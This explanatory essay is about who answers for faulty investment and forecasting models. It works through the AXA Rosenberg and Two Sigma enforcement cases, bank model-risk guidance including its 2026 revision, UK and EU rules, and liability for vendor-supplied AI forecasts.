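American courts look at how a manager reached a decision. After the crash of October 1987, members of a retirement plan sued the company that managed one of its funds. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1990, reasoning that the law requires "prudence, not prescience".

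Investment advisers in the United States have a fiduciary duty to their clients, which means they must take care and act in the clients' interests. An adviser can breach this duty by hiding a known error. Poor controls can also be an offence, because advisers must have written procedures designed to prevent violations of the law.

Firms can also be penalized for misleading claims about their use of AI, even if their forecasts do no harm. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, fined two small firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Global Predictions had advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts".

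A true number can mislead too. In 2023 the SEC penalised another adviser, Titan, for advertising an annual return of 2,700% on a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan had taken the strategy's first three weeks and assumed that the rest of the year would go equally well. A gain of about 21% in three weeks is enough to produce that figure:

$$1.212^{52/3} \approx 28$$

Money that grows 28-fold has earned 2,700%. The arithmetic is right, but three weeks of results say almost nothing about a year.

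### AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg managed institutions' money using a computer model that chose shares largely without human involvement. One part of the model estimated risks, such as the risk of holding too many shares in one industry. Another part, the optimizer, weighed those risks against expected returns and recommended a portfolio.

In April 2007 two programmers connected a new version of the risk model to the optimizer but failed to convert the risk figures to the same unit, so some arrived as decimals and others as percentages. A risk of 5% that arrived as 0.05, for example, would have counted for a hundredth of what it should. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), nobody independently checked the programmers' code, and the firm's simulations missed the error.

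In June 2009, an employee at Barr Rosenberg's investment firm found an error in its risk model and wanted to fix it immediately. Rosenberg, the firm's chairman and co-founder, had written the original model. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) describes how he told staff to keep quiet and leave the error until the next version was ready. Clients were already complaining that their portfolios held too much of certain industries, and the firm blamed the poor results on volatile markets. In October, Rosenberg told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in the model.

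The firm fixed the error that autumn, and an employee told the chief executive about it in November. But clients learned of it only on 15 April 2010, nearly ten months after the discovery and two weeks after SEC examiners arrived at the firm.

The error affected 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. The firm agreed to repay the full amount and a $25 million penalty on top. The SEC took action against the holding company, the subsidiary that built the model and the subsidiary that used it to manage money, so neither subsidiary could shift the blame to the other. The companies and Rosenberg settled without admitting or denying the findings.

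Rosenberg paid $2.5 million himself and had to leave the industry. The SEC announced this as a lifetime bar, although its order allows him to apply to return. The SEC did not charge the programmers or a senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive and later helped the investigators. According to the SEC (2012), the enforcement actions in this case were the first to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model.

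For more than two years, nobody at the firm knew about the error. The repayment covers losses from that period too, because the consultants who calculated it counted every month in which the error affected an account, whether or not anyone knew. But the case against Rosenberg is based on what he did after he learned of the error in June 2009. If he had told the clients that month, the firm might still have had to answer for its poor quality control, but he would probably have kept his career.

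### Two Sigma

Researchers at Two Sigma, a large New York hedge-fund firm, are called modelers and build models that forecast the prices of shares and other assets. The firm approved each model before using it, but some employees could still change its settings afterwards without permission. Managers knew about this weakness before anyone exploited it.

In an order of 16 January 2025, the SEC found that employees had recognised such weaknesses by March 2019 but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, one modeler made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. The SEC held the firm responsible for lacking adequate procedures and for failing to supervise him.

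Some clients lost $165 million as a result, which Two Sigma repaid. Others gained more than $400 million. Clients gained overall, but that did not excuse the firm, because an adviser can't offset one client's loss with another client's profit. Two Sigma's two advisory companies paid a combined $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. The case also covered the firm's requirement that departing employees declare they had not filed complaints with government agencies, which broke a rule that protects whistleblowers.

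The January order charged only the companies, but in September 2025 the SEC also sued the modeler, Jian Wu. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while presenting them as original.

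When one model copies another's forecast without the firm's knowledge, the copying is harmful even if the forecast is good. Suppose a firm lets each of ten models invest $10 million, believing it has ten separate forecasts. If one model copies another, the firm has only nine, and $20 million follows one of them. When the investments based on that forecast lose 10%, the firm loses $2 million instead of $1 million.

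Prosecutors charged Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering on the same day. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*), he also tested his models on data that gave a false picture of how they would perform, and the firm awarded him about $23 million for one year. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reports that employees became suspicious in 2023 when his models' forecasts proved too similar to those of other models. Two Sigma cancelled $8 million of his performance grants but had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses.

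These are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Bloomberg's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) quotes a filing in which he blamed the firm's inadequate controls on a feud between its founders. He may be right about the controls, since the SEC also found them inadequate. But weak controls would not excuse a modeler who exploited them, and the firm and the modeler can both be at fault.

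The alleged changes began more than two and a half years after employees identified the weakness. Restricting who could change an approved model would have cost far less than $255 million. The SEC did not charge any executive who could have ordered that restriction.

### How a bank manages model risk

Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. American bank regulators explained how to manage it in SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011. They have since replaced that guidance, but the basic method is the same. Suppose a bank wants to use a tool that forecasts interest-rate decisions.

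The first step is an inventory of all the models the bank uses or is developing. The entry for this tool should give its owner, purpose, input data and known weaknesses. If someone discovers an error in the tool, the bank needs the inventory to find out which trading desks depend on it. The inventory can also show that five apparently separate models all use the same data.

The next step is independent validation, normally before anyone relies on the tool. People who did not build it examine its design and data, test it on new cases and compare it with alternatives. Regulators call this "effective challenge". The reviewers need enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing in the bank to have it corrected. The employee who found the error at AXA Rosenberg lacked the standing to have it corrected.

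Once the tool is in use, the bank compares its forecasts with what happened. The bank should decide beforehand what result would be bad enough to act on. For example, if the tool gives each of 200 unrelated events an 80% chance, the bank could investigate if fewer than 149 happen, which would be rare for a well-calibrated tool.

Finally, the bank limits how people may use the tool. It might allow only forecasts about the Federal Reserve, because nobody has tested the tool on other central banks, and cap each trade at $5 million until the outcomes of the first 200 forecasts are known. Even when validation is good, a cap limits the damage from errors nobody anticipated. If the bank needs a tool urgently, it can start using the tool before validation is complete, but with tighter limits.

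Reviews and risk limits don't work if managers ignore them. JPMorgan had both before its London Whale losses, but its traders exceeded the limits hundreds of times.

### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is the covering letter for the new text, known as SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the text as *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026). The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

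The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is looser than SR 11-7. It lets banks decide how often to review each model, while SR 11-7 called for a review at least once a year. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, it also defines a model more narrowly, covering only "complex" quantitative methods and excluding simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's faulty spreadsheet would presumably still count as a model, because it applied a statistical theory of risk.

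The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices.

The guidance does not cover generative AI, which includes language models, or agentic AI, which means systems that act by themselves. A footnote excludes both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to decide for themselves what controls such tools need. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticises the agencies for this.

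The exclusion makes little sense for forecasting tools. A bank can list a tool built on a language model, score its forecasts and cap the trades based on them, just as it would with a regression. It is also unclear how a bank should treat a mixed system. In Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, for example, language models make the forecasts and a simple statistical formula corrects them. The guidance covers methods like the formula but excludes the language models, where most of the risk lies.

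The OCC has partly filled the gap. On 4 November 2026 it published a framework for its bank examiners on what it calls "super intelligence". According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework covers uses in risk management and market activities, so it could apply to an investment forecast, but it creates no new requirements. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says it is for examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks.

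The framework links the strength of controls to the harm a failure could do. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) cites the OCC's example of a simple program with permission to make transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A tool approved for internal research may need another review before anyone bases decisions on it. Missing that review is a likely problem with forecasting tools, because an analyst can start by using one to find news and end up copying its probabilities into a trade proposal.

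The OCC also suggests that examiners may treat using a tool outside its approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result seems reasonable. This is process accountability, and it is sensible here because a trader who makes money from an untested forecast has still taken a risk that the bank never agreed to.

Regulators may eventually go further. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were already asking banks about human oversight, vendors and "kill switches", and that their agencies planned a formal request for information on AI.

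Hedge funds aren't banks, so this guidance doesn't cover them. The SEC held AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma to its general rules for investment advisers, which contain no comparable instructions on how to validate a model. A fund can adopt the banks' method voluntarily, and would be wise to do so after these two cases.

### Named managers in Britain

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is meant to establish who is responsible before anything goes wrong. It began with banks in 2016 and has covered most other financial firms, including asset managers, since 2019. Regulators approve each senior manager, and the firm sets out that manager's responsibilities in writing.

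A regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule in her area and that she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Neither a loss nor the firm's breach is enough on its own. The rules also cover some less senior staff. For example, a firm has to certify every year that the people who approve its trading algorithms are fit for the job.

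Since May 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, has applied principles on model risk to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Each of these banks must make a senior manager responsible for its whole system of managing model risk. The PRA's definition of a model includes models with qualitative inputs and outputs, so it could well cover a language model that estimates a probability from news. The American guidance of 2026 would not cover such a tool.

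If Two Sigma had been a British firm, the regulator could have looked up in 2023 which senior manager was responsible for the models and asked what she had done since March 2019. She would have had to answer, and she might have had a good explanation, such as a written request for tighter access controls that her colleagues refused.

### EU trading rules and the AI Act

The EU regulates algorithmic trading under a 2014 law, MiFID II, and its detailed standards. The rules apply when a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. Firms must test their algorithms before using them, monitor trading as it happens, be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, and check for orders that are far too large or badly priced.

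Whether algorithmic trading rules apply to an AI forecast depends on how the forecast becomes an order. If software turns a 70% chance of a rate cut directly into an order for bonds, that is algorithmic trading. It usually isn't if a portfolio manager considers the same forecast and places the order herself. The classification is less clear if the software proposes orders and she approves every one within seconds.

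These rules protect markets from faulty orders more than they protect clients from poor forecasts. A cap on order size can stop a program from selling $400 million of shares instead of $4 million, but a fund can still lose money slowly by trading on overconfident forecasts.

The EU AI Act of 2024 is broader, but it has little effect on most of these tools. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. It therefore does not cover an army's forecast of an attack or an intelligence agency's forecast of a coup. The exclusion depends on the use, so a vendor that sells the same tool to a defence ministry and an investment fund must comply with the Act for the fund's use. The Act also applies if the ministry lends the tool to the police or a relief agency for ordinary civilian work.

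The Act's strictest general requirements, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. In finance these include systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness or set the price of a person's life or health insurance. The list does not include forecasts of share prices, takeovers or interest rates, so an investment forecasting tool is not normally high-risk, however much money depends on it. This is because the list mainly covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A bank that used the same language model to decide who gets a mortgage would have a high-risk system.

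A fund could still benefit from another part of the Act, which requires developers of general-purpose AI models to give technical information to companies that build products on them. A vendor whose forecasting tool runs on another company's language model should therefore be able to tell its customers something about that model's abilities and limits.

### A bad forecast from an outside vendor

Suppose a fund pays a vendor $100,000 a year for takeover forecasts. One forecast is for the deal in the earlier merger-arbitrage example, in which a share trading at $48 has a cash offer of $50 and would fall to $40 if the deal failed. The market price implies an 80% chance that the deal will close, but the vendor's tool gives 95%, which makes each share worth $49.50. The portfolio manager buys 500,000 shares for $24 million. A regulator blocks the deal, and the fund loses $4 million.

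One failed deal is weak evidence against the forecast, so the fund needs the tool's record to make a case. Suppose the tool had given 100 unrelated deals a 95% chance of success each. If its forecasts were accurate, about five would be expected to fail, and bad luck alone would be very unlikely to produce 15 failures.

Even then, the vendor may owe the fund little. Contracts for data and software often don't guarantee any particular accuracy, and they often cap damages at a year's fees, which here would be 2.5% of the loss. The fund has a stronger claim if the vendor broke a specific promise, for example if the contract required a month's notice of any change to the model and the vendor switched to a new language model a week before the forecast without telling the fund. But the cap may still apply, and the fund has to show that the old model would have given a forecast low enough to stop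 the purchase. The cap is less likely to protect a vendor that lied about its backtest, because courts generally don't let a company use a contract to escape liability for fraud.

The best time to decide who bears which risk is therefore when the contract is negotiated. Mayer Brown recommends that banks define an AI agent's permitted uses in the contract in testable terms and require the vendor to supply the details the bank needs for its inventory. Besides notice of changes to the model, a fund could ask for a record of all past forecasts and the right to end the contract if the Brier score becomes worse than an agreed baseline. A small fund may lack the bargaining power to get all this, but it can still keep its own record of the forecasts and risk less money on them.

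The portfolio manager is responsible for the trade. Her employer will want to know whether she stayed within her limits, used the tool for an approved purpose and considered why the market price implied a probability of 80%. She made a serious mistake if she had read that the regulator was about to object and bought anyway because the tool forecast 95%. The bet was reasonable, even though it lost, if she checked the filings and found no sign of an objection.

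The firm answers to its clients for all of this, including its choice of vendor. Under the EU's algorithmic trading standards, an investment firm that buys software remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations. Under American guidance, banks should likewise validate a vendor's product and compare its outputs with outcomes, even if the vendor keeps its code secret.

Clients bear whatever loss remains. They normally have a contract with the firm but not with the vendor, so they can't easily sue the vendor. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not a fund's trading losses.

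| What an inquiry finds | Who is likely to bear the $4 million loss |
|---|---|
| The forecast was well calibrated and the trade was within its limits | The clients |
| The vendor changed the model without the promised notice | The vendor pays up to $100,000, and the clients bear the rest unless the firm was also at fault |
| The clients' agreement allowed only 250,000 shares | The firm repays $2 million for the excess, and the clients bear the rest |
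| The firm knew the tool was faulty and hid it | The firm repays the clients, and a regulator may also penalise the firm and the people who hid the fault |

In the AXA Rosenberg case, the subsidiary that built the model was a registered investment adviser with a fiduciary duty. An outside vendor may have no such duty if it sells the same general forecasts to everyone. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1985, in a case about investment newsletters, that American law exempts genuine publishers of impersonal advice from the rules for advisers. A vendor that tailors its recommendations to a particular client's portfolio is much more likely to count as an adviser. It is still unclear whether a chatbot that answers each client's own questions would count as a publisher or an adviser.

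### Can a manager answer for a model she does not understand?

Many managers will object that it is unfair to hold them responsible for a model they can't understand. A senior manager at a bank may have trained as a lawyer, and neither she nor her engineers can predict what a language model will do. The responsibility gap arises here too, but the law assigns responsibility to a named person.

The usual reply is that her duty concerns the decision to use the model. She needs to know whether someone independent tested it, how much the bank could lose if it fails, and who can switch it off, but not why it gave a deal a 95% chance of closing. If she limits any trade based on the model to 0.1% of the bank's capital and has the model switched off if losses reach 0.5%, she controls most of the harm it can do without having to understand its code.

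British regulators have already applied this reasoning to ordinary software. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system supplied by a sister company, and many then couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. It did not expect him to have found the faults himself. A manager who relies on the vendor's backtest when buying an AI forecasting tool would be making much the same mistake.

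But Abarca was a technology specialist, and it is easier to get evidence that a computer system is ready than evidence that forecasts will stay accurate. A manager can test a tool on 300 takeovers and still not know how it will perform in the next financial crisis. She may also be unable to find out how many competitors use the same vendor and will sell at the same time. If no reasonable step would have revealed the problem, she has not breached her duty, and the clients bear the loss. Having no one at fault is less troubling here than after a mistaken air strike, because investors accept some risk of loss in return for the chance of a profit.

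The reply fails if the manager did not really make the decision. Suppose the board has already bought the tool, refuses to pay for validators and then names her as the person responsible. She becomes a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. She can ask for the validators in writing and refuse the role if the board says no, but many people in her position would find that hard. A regulator should therefore check whether she had the money and authority to act and, if not, who denied them to her.

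Personal liability can also make managers too cautious. Suppose a tool would earn clients an extra $10 million a year on average but has a 2% chance each year of a failure that would end the manager's career. The clients would probably want her to use it, but she may well refuse, because managers aren't investigated for passing up a useful tool. Regulators can reduce this problem by saying in advance which checks are enough. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, to publish guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers who use AI.
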